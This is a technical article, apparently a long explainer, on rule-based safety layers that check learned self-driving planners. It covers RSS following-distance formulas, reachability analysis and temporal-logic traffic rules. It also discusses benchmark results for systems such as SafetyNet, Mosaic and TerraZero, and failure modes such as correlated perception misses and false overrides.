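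Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s², b_min is 4 and b_max is 8. The terms are then 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, which makes 43.2 metres. If the rear car can count on braking at 6 m/s², the third term drops to 38.5 and the distance to 23.9 metres. Other changes to the same case matter too:

| Change to the worked case | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2 m |
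| Own braking at least 6 m/s² | 23.9 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 62.6 m |
| Front car can stop dead | 68.2 m |

A learned planner that proposes to follow at 30 metres would therefore break the rule with b_min at 4 and satisfy it with b_min at 6. The lower value causes more overrides, but the higher one is safe only if the car can brake that hard, which it may not be able to do on a wet road. The higher value also lets a lane carry more traffic. At this speed, a lane full of five-metre cars could carry about 2,500 cars an hour with b_min at 6, but only 1,500 with b_min at 4. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and want regulators to set the values.

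Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap falls below the minimum, and the rear car must then carry out a proper response. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If the car starts from a safe distance, this response prevents a collision until the distance is safe again, and the same argument applies the next time the situation becomes dangerous. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof of this result for cars following one another.

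RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. It assumes that both cars drift towards each other during the response time and then correct, and it adds a small allowance for the wobble of normal driving. A situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes have no lengthwise gap, but they are safe if the sideways gap is large enough. If one drifts across, it has to stop its sideways movement. The software repeats the calculation for each nearby road user and applies the tightest limit, so it doesn't have to consider every combination of their possible actions.

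The "responsibility" in the name comes from the duty of care in tort law. No car can avoid every crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if another car drives into it. RSS is meant to keep a car from ever causing a crash and to have it make up for other people's reasonable mistakes when it can.

### What might the other driver do?

RSS is one of three broad ways to treat other road users. The simplest is to predict a single path for each of them and check the trajectory against it. This interferes least with the planner, but the check is only as accurate as the prediction. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) tested a safety filter on an already trained cruise-control system. The filter predicted that the car ahead would hold its speed. When that car braked at 4 m/s², the error reached more than four times what the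 filter had allowed for. Adding braking and accelerating lead cars to the predictions fixed this in all 120 episodes inspected, but these additions were chosen after seeing the failures.

The next option is to allow for any behavior within reasonable limits, as RSS and NVIDIA's Safety Force Field do. Safety Force Field extends the last-moment logic described earlier to every road user, allowing for braking anywhere between a required minimum and the physical maximum. Two road users must both start their safety procedures, or do something at least as good, before their regions of space and time overlap.

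Unlike RSS, the Safety Force Field considers forward and sideways movement together. NVIDIA argues that a model with separate forward and sideways safety distances would prevent a car from edging diagonally into a slow, crowded lane, because at some point the car would be too close to the vehicle behind in both directions. The Safety Force Field's basic constraint leaves out reaction time, so each developer has to add a margin for it.

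The standards body IEEE published standard 2846 in April 2022 to get developers to agree on which assumptions they need. The standard lists the behaviour that a safety model must allow for in common situations. IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and happens at a "credible or measurable rate". When one car follows another, the required assumption is a maximum braking rate for the car ahead, but IEEE's overview gives this only as a symbol. Developers must find the number themselves, for example from recordings of traffic, as *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) does.

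Regulators had set very few such numbers when IEEE wrote its overview. German rules let a car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². A UN regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking by the car itself at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, so the 23.9-metre distance above relies on emergency braking.

Pedestrians' movements are harder to bound. Studies that IEEE reviewed put the maximum speed at 1.8 m/s for walking and 12.4 m/s for running, which is about the top speed of a champion sprinter. At those speeds, a pedestrian covers 3.6 metres in two seconds when walking and almost 25 metres when running. If a rule layer assumed that anyone on the pavement might run that fast, the car could hardly move in a city.

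**Reachability analysis** makes the fewest assumptions. It computes every place that each road user could occupy at each future moment, and does the same for the car, including its tracking errors. The trajectory passes if

O_car(t) ∩ O_others(t) = ∅ for every time t in the period checked,

where O is the set of places a road user could occupy. In other words, the two sets never share a point. This still doesn't cover every physically possible motion. Althoff and Dolan assume that others obey the traffic rules until the car sees them break one, and from then on the software no longer counts on that rule.

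On a single straight lane, reachability analysis and RSS give much the same answer if they use the same limits. They differ more when other cars can change lanes. Suppose a car in the next lane is slightly ahead and driving straight. A check based on a single prediction assumes that the car will stay in its lane, so the learned planner's trajectory passes. The trajectory also passes under RSS while the sideways distance is safe. Reachability analysis accounts for every legal lane change the other car could make, so after a second or two the set of positions it could reach may cover the road ahead, and the trajectory may fail.

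These sets grow quickly. If a car travelling at 20 m/s can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s², its front bumper could be anywhere in an 8-metre stretch of road after one second. After three seconds the stretch is 71 metres long, assuming no speed limit. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, warn that over long periods the sets can block the whole road.

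Their remedy is a fail-safe manoeuvre, similar to the fail-safe trajectory that Spieker and colleagues require. The software checks this manoeuvre together with the first part of the planner's trajectory, and relies on ordinary predictions for the rest until the car gets closer. In their simulated motorway example, the car follows its planned trajectory but has a verified swerve onto the hard shoulder ready in case a neighbouring car cuts in. The calculation took 16 milliseconds.

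The choice of fail-safe manoeuvre also affects how often the layer intervenes. From 20 m/s, a car takes five seconds to stop at 4 m/s² and ten seconds at 2 m/s². Gentler braking is more comfortable, but the set of positions that other road users could reach has longer to grow, so more trajectories fail the safety check. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

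Stricter assumptions catch more dangerous trajectories because they cover more of what other road users might do, but they also stop the car unnecessarily more often because most of those actions never happen. The fail-safe approach reduces this trade-off considerably. Althoff said in an announcement from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2020) that simulations of everyday traffic showed no loss of driving performance. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from the layer's designers and from simulation rather than real traffic. Recent work also combines approaches. *SanDRA* (2025) checks a language model's driving decisions, using other vehicles' most likely paths for traffic rules and their full reachable sets for collisions.

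### Turning traffic law into a formula

A trajectory can avoid every collision and still run a red light, so the layer needs separate checks for traffic law. Some of these require information beyond the trajectory. For a red light, the software must identify which light applies to the car's lane and predict what colour it will be when the car arrives. For a stop sign, it needs a record of whether the car has already stopped, because a car pulling away after a proper stop may have the same trajectory as one rolling through. Right of way depends on which other road users are approaching and sometimes on who arrived first.

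RSS treats a green light as priority over other traffic, but a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction. NVIDIA goes further and keeps traffic law out of its collision layer altogether, so that a misread sign or light can't switch off basic collision avoidance.

To check a law automatically, engineers can write it in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "within three seconds" to ordinary logic. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, do this with Chinese traffic law. Slightly shortened, their rule for a red light is:

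□ (red ∧ distance to line < 2 ∧ ¬turning right → ◇[0,3] speed < 0.5)

The square means "always" and the diamond means "at some point in the next three seconds". Whenever the light is red and the car is within two metres of the line, the car must slow to under 0.5 m/s within three seconds, unless it is turning right. Engineers added the two metres and three seconds, which aren't in the law, to make the rule precise. The result isn't quite what a police officer would enforce, because the formula allows a car doing 5 m/s to start braking two metres before the line and stop three metres beyond it.

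REDriver decides whether a trajectory is legal and computes a robustness score for how close it comes to breaking the law. If the speed limit is 90 km/h and the planned top speed is 85 km/h, the score is 5. When several conditions must all hold, the score is the lowest of their individual scores. If the score falls below a threshold, REDriver finds the earliest point where this happens and changes the variable that would raise the score most.

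In one worked example, the car is due to be 8.15 metres from the stop line after six seconds and past it after eight, when the light is red. The score at six seconds is 8.15 − 2 = 6.15, which is below the threshold of 10, so REDriver moves the six-second position back by 7.7 metres. It changes no other position. In the new trajectory, the car travels 3.3 metres in two seconds and 16.6 metres in the next two, and still ends past the line. Sun and colleagues accept such inconsistencies because they treat the planner as a black box and expect it to supply a new trajectory soon. It would be sensible to add a feasibility check after the repair.

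They tested REDriver on Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo, in simulated situations where Apollo was known to break the law. At one junction, with 100 runs per setting, the threshold made a huge difference:

| Threshold | Lawful runs out of 100 | Share of trajectories changed |
|---|---|---|
| No REDriver | 18 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 24 | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 85 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 96 | 3.6% |
| 1.0 | 35 | 42.6% |
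| 1.2 | 24 | 41.2% |

REDriver sometimes acted too late when its threshold was very low, and at a threshold of 1 or more it changed trajectories that were already lawful, because many lawful trajectories score exactly 1. At a busier T-junction, the best setting raised the number of lawful runs only from 45 to 55, and the strictest lowered it to 39, so a stricter rule layer can make the driving worse even by the layer's own standard.

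An override can make the car go as well as brake. Some of Apollo's violations came from too much caution, such as stopping at a green light with room to cross, and REDriver corrected these by making the car proceed.

### What a proof covers

Several of these methods come with mathematical proofs, but each proof applies only to a model of traffic. The RSS proof no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than b_max. NVIDIA's proof rules out collisions between road users only if they all follow its constraints. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, a later paper by Pek and others, uses the term "legal safety" for a narrower guarantee, that the car won't cause an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules.

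The proofs also largely assume that perception works. Althoff and Dolan assume that the sensors detect every relevant road user, but allow for errors in the measured positions and speeds. Sun and colleagues assume accurate sensor data. According to the scope statement on IEEE's working-group page, standard 2846 doesn't cover perception and prediction errors or guarantee the safety of the whole system. NVIDIA's answer to missed road users is to run the calculation on at least three separate perception systems and allow only the actions that a majority of them permit, which helps unless most of them make the same mistake.

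Engineers also choose the size of the allowed errors. Althoff and Dolan let them pick limits that cover, for example, 99.999 percent of cases, and the guarantee then holds only with that probability. If this meant one failure in 100,000 checks, a car running ten checks a second would exceed its limits about every 2.8 hours, though usually with no obstacle close enough to hit.

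## How much safer does a rule layer make the car, and what does it cost?

The simplest way to measure the benefit of a rule layer is to run the same learned planner with and without it and count the collisions. Researchers have to do this in closed loop, because each override changes where the car goes next. In published tests, rule layers have cut collisions by about 17 to 95 percent, depending on the planner, the checks and the definition of a collision. The rule layer also often makes the car drive more slowly.

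### SafetyNet in simulation

In 2021, Vitelli and colleagues ran one of the more complete tests, trying the same planner and rule layer both in simulation and on public streets. Their planner is simple by today's standards. They recorded 380 hours of driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco and divided it into 25-second scenes, using 300 hours to train the planner and 80 to test it.

SafetyNet's rule layer rejects a trajectory that exceeds limits on acceleration, jerk or curvature. It also rejects one that leaves the drivable surface, runs a stop sign or red light, or violates another road user's right of way. It checks the trajectory for collisions with the predicted positions of other road users and requires a minimum distance, headway and time to collision. The team usually set the acceleration and jerk limits for comfort, so some rejected trajectories would have been unpleasant but safe.

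When a planned trajectory fails the safety check, the rule layer replaces it with the closest safe alternative from a set of lane-following trajectories. Each of these holds a speed, keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead or makes an emergency stop.

In the simulator, other vehicles followed their recorded paths but could brake to avoid a collision. The layer made a large difference:

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With rule layer | Change |
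|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

A "collision" in this table means coming within 5 centimetres of another road user, a fixed obstacle or the edge of the road. The planner alone had one about every 11 miles, but many of these may have involved a kerb rather than another vehicle. Leaving the drivable surface was one of the main reasons for overrides, and the researchers reviewed the failures by hand and found that the planner tended to cut corners.

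In a close call, the car avoided a collision but came within 25 centimetres of another road user, had a time to collision under 1.5 seconds, or had a headway under one second. Close calls fell less than collisions did, probably partly because some of the prevented collisions became close calls. Collisions and close calls together fell by 70 percent, from 166 to about 50 per 1,000 miles.

The 95 percent figure is less precise than it looks. At an average of 15 miles per hour, 80 hours of test driving would cover 1,200 miles, so a rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles would mean only five or six collisions. The figure also differs from the share of unsafe trajectories the layer catches. A planner heading for a parked van proposes an unsafe trajectory many times before the impact, and the layer can prevent the collision even if it misses the first few. The car can also crash even if the layer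 catches every unsafe trajectory, because the fallback trajectory may be bad.

The researchers also traced some of the planner's other mistakes. It didn't adequately account for the size of large vehicles, so it planned paths that would have hit a bus. Near traffic lights, it sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic. The researchers attributed this failure to the synthetic disturbances they had added to the training data, the same remedy that ChauffeurNet used. In the examples they show, the rule layer prevented the collisions even though the underlying causes had not been fixed.

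The rule layer didn't catch every failure. In one simulation, the last trajectory to pass its checks had brought the car close to the centre line just as an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The layer did not limit how close the car could come to a lane boundary, and the fallback trajectory left uncomfortably little room.

The main drawback was passiveness, which the researchers define as being behind the recorded human driver's position and driving more than 5 m/s slower. This happened every 3.6 miles with the rule layer and every 4.7 miles without it. Vitelli and colleagues consider the increase necessary to reduce collisions. Most of the passiveness still came from the planner itself. Sudden braking became much rarer with the layer, probably because it rejects trajectories with too much jerk.

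### SafetyNet on the road

The team then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The planner merged, yielded to pedestrians and steered around parked cars. The rule layer controlled the car for about 7.9 percent of the driving time.

Vitelli and colleagues take the 7.9 percent figure as confirmation that the planner drives safely more than 90 percent of the time. That is a reasonable rough reading, but the figure doesn't show how many times the layer intervened. In ten hours of driving, 7.9 percent is 47 minutes, which could be a few long stops or hundreds of brief corrections. The figure also includes overrides for comfort and any false overrides caused by bad predictions, and it leaves out unsafe trajectories that the layer missed.

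The road test was also too short to confirm the simulated result. At the simulated rates, 150 miles of driving would lead to about 14 collisions without the layer and fewer than one with it, so one would expect no collisions whether the true reduction is 95 percent or 99. Similar road figures for today's robotaxis would be far more useful, but companies rarely publish them.

### Mosaic: two planners and one verifier

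SafetyNet's test compares one planner with and without a rule layer. *Mosaic*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, separates the possible benefit of using hand-written rules to reject unsafe trajectories from that of using them to choose the best of those that remain.

The tests used nuPlan, which builds short scenarios from recorded city driving. Its Val14 set has 1,118 scenarios of 14 types, such as turning left, changing lanes and waiting for a pedestrian. In the reactive version, other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so they slow down if the tested car pulls in ahead of them. Each scenario is scored from 0 to 100. Serious faults, such as an at-fault collision or leaving the drivable area, can reduce the score to zero, while progress, comfort and keeping to the speed limit contribute to a weighted average. The benchmark score is the mean over all scenarios.

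Mosaic combines the hand-written PDM-Closed with a version of FlowDrive, a learned planner, that already includes some hand-written post-processing. It uses the same arbitration method as Spieker and colleagues. At each step, the system works as follows:

1. Both planners propose a trajectory.
2. A shared verifier assumes that all other road users will keep their current velocity, and rejects any trajectory that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds.
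3. A scoring function ranks the trajectories that pass, and the car follows the best one.
4. If neither passes, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

The scoring function multiplies five numbers between 0 and 1:

S = C · A · D · G · P

C is the collision score, A is the share of positions inside the drivable area, D penalises driving against traffic, and G penalises standing still. P is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 7), progress (5) and comfort (2).

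This function penalizes collisions but doesn't rule them out. C is one minus the fraction of the car's area that overlaps another road user, so a trajectory in which a tenth of the car's area overlaps another vehicle keeps 90 percent of its score and can outscore a safe trajectory that makes much less progress. The verifier rejects the colliding trajectory outright.

The researchers then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. They also ran each planner in its original form, with the weaker safety check that both planners already contained:

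| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Scenarios scoring zero | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both planners, no verifier | 40 | 38 | 92.82 |
| PDM-Closed, original check | 25 | 35 | 92.18 |
| FlowDrive, original check | 25 | 32 | 92.96 |
| PDM-Closed, shared verifier | 17 | 28 | 92.37 |
| FlowDrive, shared verifier | 15 | 23 | 93.37 |
| Both planners, shared verifier | 16 | 17 | 94.18 |

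The gain in safety came from verification, which cut collisions from 40 to 16. Adding a second planner brought no further reduction, since the difference between 15, 16 and 17 collisions is within the noise. Choosing between planners did raise the score by 0.8 points over FlowDrive with the same verifier, and fewer scenarios scored zero.

The shared verifier also did better than the original checks, which worked only below 5 m/s and braked at about 4 m/s². It works at all speeds and brakes twice as hard, at 8 m/s². The experiment doesn't show how much each change helped, and braking that hard creates other dangers, such as a collision from behind.

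Of the 16 remaining collisions, the researchers attribute ten to the benchmark. Five scenarios began in a collision or just before an unavoidable one, and five contained false or unstable detections that nuPlan treats as real objects. Four of the other collisions came from perception noise and the assumption of constant velocity, and in the last two the other vehicle was really to blame. No planner could have avoided the first ten, so they probably occurred without the verifier as well. If those ten are excluded from both counts, the verifier cut collisions from about 30 to 6, or by 80 percent instead of 60.

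Having a second planner also made emergency stops rarer. FlowDrive's trajectory failed verification in 0.37 percent of time steps and PDM-Closed's in 0.45 percent, but both failed in only 0.12 percent (197 of 166,806). In about two thirds of the steps where FlowDrive failed, the car could follow PDM-Closed's trajectory instead of making an emergency stop.

Mosaic's verifier checks only for at-fault collisions within two seconds, while SafetyNet's layer also enforces comfort, headway and traffic law. FlowDrive's 0.37 percent and SafetyNet's 7.9 percent therefore can't be used to compare how safe the two planners are.

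Mosaic needed 2.0 seconds of computing per scenario, compared with 1.7 for FlowDrive alone. In four of the 14 scenario types, it scored up to 2.4 points below the better planner because it sometimes switched to the weaker one.

### Tests that start from camera images

In nuPlan, the planner and the verifier use the same ready-made list of road users. A rule layer's task is harder when a neural network must first find those road users in camera images.

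Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, tested this on Bench2Drive, a benchmark with 220 simulated routes covering 44 kinds of scenario. They added a system called CLRE after an unchanged end-to-end planner called VAD. CLRE starts from VAD's trajectory and several other manoeuvres, such as braking and swerving, and adjusts each to balance progress against distance from other road users. It then discards any candidate that would bring the car within 5 centimetres of another road user's predicted position in the next three seconds. The car follows the best remaining candidate, or the centre line of its route if none remains. Separately, a forward radar limits the car's speed as it approaches an obstacle.

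Collisions fell from 117 with VAD to 97 with CLRE. The car also drove further with CLRE, so collisions per kilometre fell proportionally more, from 8.19 to 5.62. It completed an average of 72 percent of each route, up from 56 percent. VAD sometimes stalled, and on one route that CLRE finished, VAD kept the brakes on at the start until time ran out. Hand-written rules can therefore make a car less passive if designers write them to reward progress.

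Even so, more than five collisions per kilometre is a terrible result. Bench2Drive is full of difficult situations, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary roads, but CLRE clearly couldn't make a weak planner safe. Its collision check relies on VAD's predictions of other road users, so it misses any pedestrian that VAD misses, although the radar may still help.

Hu and colleagues also removed parts of CLRE and repeated the first 36 routes:

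| Version of CLRE | Collisions | Collisions per km | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 | 3.18 | 22 |
| Without the final collision check | 17 | 5.40 | 20 |
| Without the reward for progress | 2 | 0.79 | 15 |

The version without a reward for progress had the fewest collisions, but its average speed dropped from 2.4 to 1.6 m/s. Hu and colleagues warn that a stalled car may never reach the hazard, so even this version's low collision rate per kilometre is hard to interpret.

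Stricter checks also leave the car with fewer options. CLRE considers only the most probable path for each road user. When researchers required trajectories to stay clear of every path with a probability of at least 10 percent in an offline test, the share of planning cycles with no acceptable trajectory rose from 11.2 to 22.6 percent.

CLRE can run in the simulator, which pauses until each command is ready, but it isn't fast enough for a real car yet. On a powerful desktop computer, it adds about 100 milliseconds to the 132 that VAD takes, while the simulated car needs a new command every 50 milliseconds.

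Look found a similar trade-off when it replaced UniAD's learned planner altogether. All sixteen textbook planners collided less often per step than UniAD's planner. The best two also completed more of the route, but the other fourteen drove more slowly and completed less. UniAD's planner already includes a step that pushes its trajectory away from predicted obstacles, yet it hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, compared with 13 for the best textbook planner. A weak correction can therefore leave many crashes that a better planner could avoid using the same perception.

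Competitors in sensor-based benchmarks still add checks of this kind. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the AlpaSim challenge in which a learned model scores a fixed set of candidate trajectories. The car follows the highest-scoring one that passes a separate filter for collisions and road edges.

### Could better training replace the rules?

Waymo calls its separate validation layer "non-negotiable" for expanding service at Level 4, where the car drives without human supervision within a defined area. The company argues that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end network reaches its decisions. Waymo's layer is itself AI-based, so this argument supports having an independent check more than it supports hand-written rules.

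Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has made the best-known case against writing such rules. In a talk quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, he said Tesla used to prefer a modular approach because it was easier to debug, "but what we found out was that codifying human values was really difficult." For example, the right moment to brake depends on the speed, the road and what the driver behind expects, and no simple formula covers all of these. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he has also used examples from real driving to argue that Tesla's network can learn subtle value judgements.

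According to Sequoia Capital, Alex Kendall founded Wayve on a similar belief, that one large network would outperform hand-coded systems. Wayve's cars now carry Uber passengers in London, but IoT Insider reports that a trained driver supervises from inside the car. The service may show that the network can handle London's streets, but it doesn't test whether the network would be safe without that driver.

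These are good reasons not to write a whole planner by hand, but much weaker reasons not to check its output.

Benchmark results offer better evidence that rules may be unnecessary. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested Gigaflow on nuPlan without training it on nuPlan data. It scored 93.8 on the reactive test, 0.4 points below Mosaic, and had 15 collisions in the 1,118 scenarios. The researchers examined each collision and found that nine were unavoidable because of sensor noise or an invalid starting position. In four, a simulated pedestrian walked into the car while it was stopped or trying to get out of the way, and in two, another vehicle ran a red light. By their account, a rule layer would have had almost no planning errors to correct.

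In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained a network entirely by self-play, with no human driving data. It has no fallback planner, and it scored 94.19 on the same test, against Mosaic's 94.18. Its collision score of 99.02 corresponds to roughly 11 at-fault collisions in 1,118 scenarios, compared with Mosaic's 16.

TerraZero's lead is much clearer on interPlan, an 80-scenario benchmark of rare situations such as construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalkers. It scored 70.87 to Mosaic's 54.10. Wu and colleagues argue that hand-written planners need separate tuning for ordinary and unusual traffic, citing SPDM, an extended version of PDM-Closed. Increasing SPDM's candidate trajectories per step from 15 to 60 raised its interPlan score from 42.00 to 63.66 but lowered its Val14 score from 92.28 to 91.60.

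The interPlan result is impressive, but those situations weren't entirely new to TerraZero, because its simulator had filled the training maps with construction cones, crashed cars and jaywalkers. The developers had also put explicit rules in the simulator instead of the car, so collisions, wrong-way driving and other violations were detected and penalised during training.

That approach works only if the training covers the right rules. Sisask and colleagues, for example, trained planners without any incentive to stop at stop signs. How readily Gigaflow runs a red light depends on a setting that its users can change. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that the nuPlan score doesn't count red-light violations and strongly rewards progress, so a planner that runs red lights could still score well.

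The larger problem is the short distance tested. By their account, each nuPlan scenario covers less than 100 metres, so all 1,118 add up to less than 112 kilometres. They also cite an estimate that human drivers in San Francisco have as much as one crash per 24,800 kilometres, more than 200 times the scenarios' total distance. The scenarios are harder than average driving, but still far too few to measure rare errors.

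A planner that makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 kilometres would probably get through nuPlan without making any. A fleet using that planner and driving a million kilometres a week would make 100 of these mistakes each week, and a rule layer that stopped 90 percent of them would leave ten. Gigaflow and TerraZero show that a planner can reach the top of this benchmark without a rule layer, but not that a driverless fleet can operate safely without one. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who developed Gigaflow, worked only in simulation, largely left out perception, and say that more work is needed before anyone can make claims about the physical world. A more direct test would run one of these planners with and without a rule layer over a much greater distance, using real sensor data.

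### What guardrails leave unsolved

GM's Agarwal accepts that guardrails make an end-to-end system safer, but argues that engineers still can't easily inspect or validate the network, and that it still needs a great deal of training data. GM therefore keeps the guardrails and adds the human-readable maps and tracked objects described earlier. Agarwal's post contains no test results, so the benefit of these additions is unproven.

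In *Are we on the edge of a ChatGPT moment for autonomous driving*, Mobileye wants developers to be able to fix a reproducible mistake immediately without making the system worse elsewhere, and it doubts that a pure end-to-end system could let regulators dictate its exact behaviour. Mobileye developed RSS, so it has a commercial interest in explicit rules. A rule layer would partly meet these demands, since an engineer can raise a minimum following distance without retraining anything, but the planner would still propose following too closely.

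Agarwal's point about inspection applies even when the layer works perfectly. Suppose the layer stops a car whose planner was about to run a red light. The planner may have missed the light, matched it to the wrong lane, or learned from drivers who ran red lights. Each fault needs a different repair, and engineers can't tell from the override alone which one occurred.

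## When does the rule layer itself fail or do harm?

A rule layer can stop a car from running a red light only if it has correct information about the light. If the perception software reports a red light as green and the rule layer relies on that report, the rule layer won't override a planner that drives through. A rule layer can also do harm when the planner has made no mistake, for example by braking hard for an object that isn't there.

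### When both miss the same object

It is tempting to multiply failure rates. Suppose the planner's perception misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and a separate checking system also misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same pedestrian once in a million. But the correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(planner's system misses) × P(checker misses, given that the planner's system missed)

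If the rule layer uses the planner's own perception, the last term is 1 and the rate stays at one in 1,000. The layer may still catch bad planning, but it does not protect pedestrians that the perception system misses.

Separate systems do better, though often not as well as multiplying their miss rates would imply. Suppose 1 percent of pedestrians appear in fog or glare, where each system misses one in ten, and neither system misses anyone elsewhere. Each system then misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same pedestrian in 1% × 1/10 × 1/10 of cases, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the one in a million that multiplying the overall rates gives, even though the systems share no software, and testing each system separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

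Developers have a strong reason to want independence, because it makes testing feasible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that proving a very low rate of dangerous sensing errors by driving alone would take more than a billion hours, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. Two independent systems that each fail in one hour out of about 32,000 would fail together once in a billion hours. The researchers assume approximate independence, which lets the joint failure rate exceed the product of the two systems' rates by a constant factor. With a factor of 100, as in the fog example, the two systems would fail together once in ten million hours.

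They argue that the factor is small because sensors have different weaknesses. Radar works in bad weather but may react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras work poorly in bad weather but don't react to those objects. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects in it, while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there.

The argument that different sensors fail independently is reasonable for the sensors themselves but weaker for the software that processes their data. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found that developers can't assume neural networks make independent errors, even when the networks use different sources of data. Those preliminary results don't directly cover sensors as different as cameras and radar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes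 other faults that can defeat a mix of sensors. A software fault can freeze or delay data before the system combines it, and a calibration fault can shift objects to the wrong place while every sensor appears to be working.

One remedy is to keep the sensing channels separate. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) proposes one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar, each good enough to drive the car if the other fails. Zoox's collision checker has its own perception for a similar reason, whereas Waymo's trajectory generator also supplies signals for validation. If either channel can stop the car, the car misses fewer objects but also stops for false alarms from both.

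### Certified control

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) doubt that a second perception system can solve the problem. They want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, intervenes only when necessary, and still prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions. In snow, a simple lidar monitor may brake for snowflakes. If it ignores nearby reflections until they make up 10 percent of the points, it may miss a motorcycle that accounts for fewer. A filter that distinguishes snow from motorcycles would help, but it would make the monitor much harder to verify.

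Their alternative is to make the planner's side of the system supply evidence that its plan is safe. For driving straight ahead, this works as follows:

1. The main software filters out the snow and selects lidar points that show a clear path. It sends them to the monitor with the proposed action, in a package called a certificate. The lidar unit has digitally signed its readings, so the main software can leave some out but can't invent any.
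2. The monitor checks that no point is closer than the car's stopping distance.
3. It checks that the points cover the lane from side to side and from top to bottom, with no gap above a set size.
4. If either check fails, the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

A lidar reading is direct evidence that nothing stands between the sensor and the point of reflection. If the main software mistakes a fallen branch for snow and discards its reflections, the certificate has a gap where the branch is, and the monitor rejects the certificate without having to recognise the branch.

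Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted certificates when only confetti lay ahead. When the researchers altered the main software so that it wrongly filtered out the cables, the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that produced the certificates, and the researchers proved that those 32 lines met their specification.

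The guarantee covers only obstacles that exceed the permitted gap in both width and height, so a tall, thin pole could go undetected. The monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock, and a certificate about the lane ahead doesn't protect a pedestrian who is about to step into it. A bug in the main software can produce a poor certificate and stop the car unnecessarily. The method also needs a planner whose decisions engineers can justify with explicit evidence, which is difficult for an end-to-end network. For stationary obstacles, it is still the most convincing way to address the risk that the planner and the rule layer miss the same object, though tests with a model car and confetti are very different from driving on a winter motorway.

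### Braking too late

A rule layer may detect the danger correctly and still fail because no safe trajectory is left. The car in the earlier examples, travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 6 m/s², needs 18.75 metres to stop. If it starts braking one second late, it has 3.75 metres left and hits the obstacle at

√(15² − 2 × 6 × 3.75) = 13.4 m/s

or about 48 km/h. A delay of one second has turned a safe stop into a crash at nearly full speed.

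Jackson and colleagues say automatic emergency braking isn't enough for a self-driving car because it may respond only once a collision is unavoidable. Simplex instead intervenes while recovery is still possible, but this works only if the software's assumptions about braking and other road users are right. If a child runs out from behind a van, recovery may already be impossible when the sensors first detect the child. Braking hard is still worthwhile then, because a slower impact does less damage.

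### False overrides

A rule layer that intervenes earlier acts on weaker evidence, so it makes more false overrides, which can cause a crash in fast traffic. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway brakes as hard as it can for a phantom object, and the driver behind, at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake equally hard, the second driver needs a gap of at least 45 metres to avoid a collision, but a driver following one second behind has only 30 metres.

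False overrides can also outnumber real ones, even when the rule layer is fairly accurate. If a good planner proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and the layer reacts to a hazard that isn't there once in 100 hours, ten of every eleven overrides are false. The share of false overrides rises as the planner improves.

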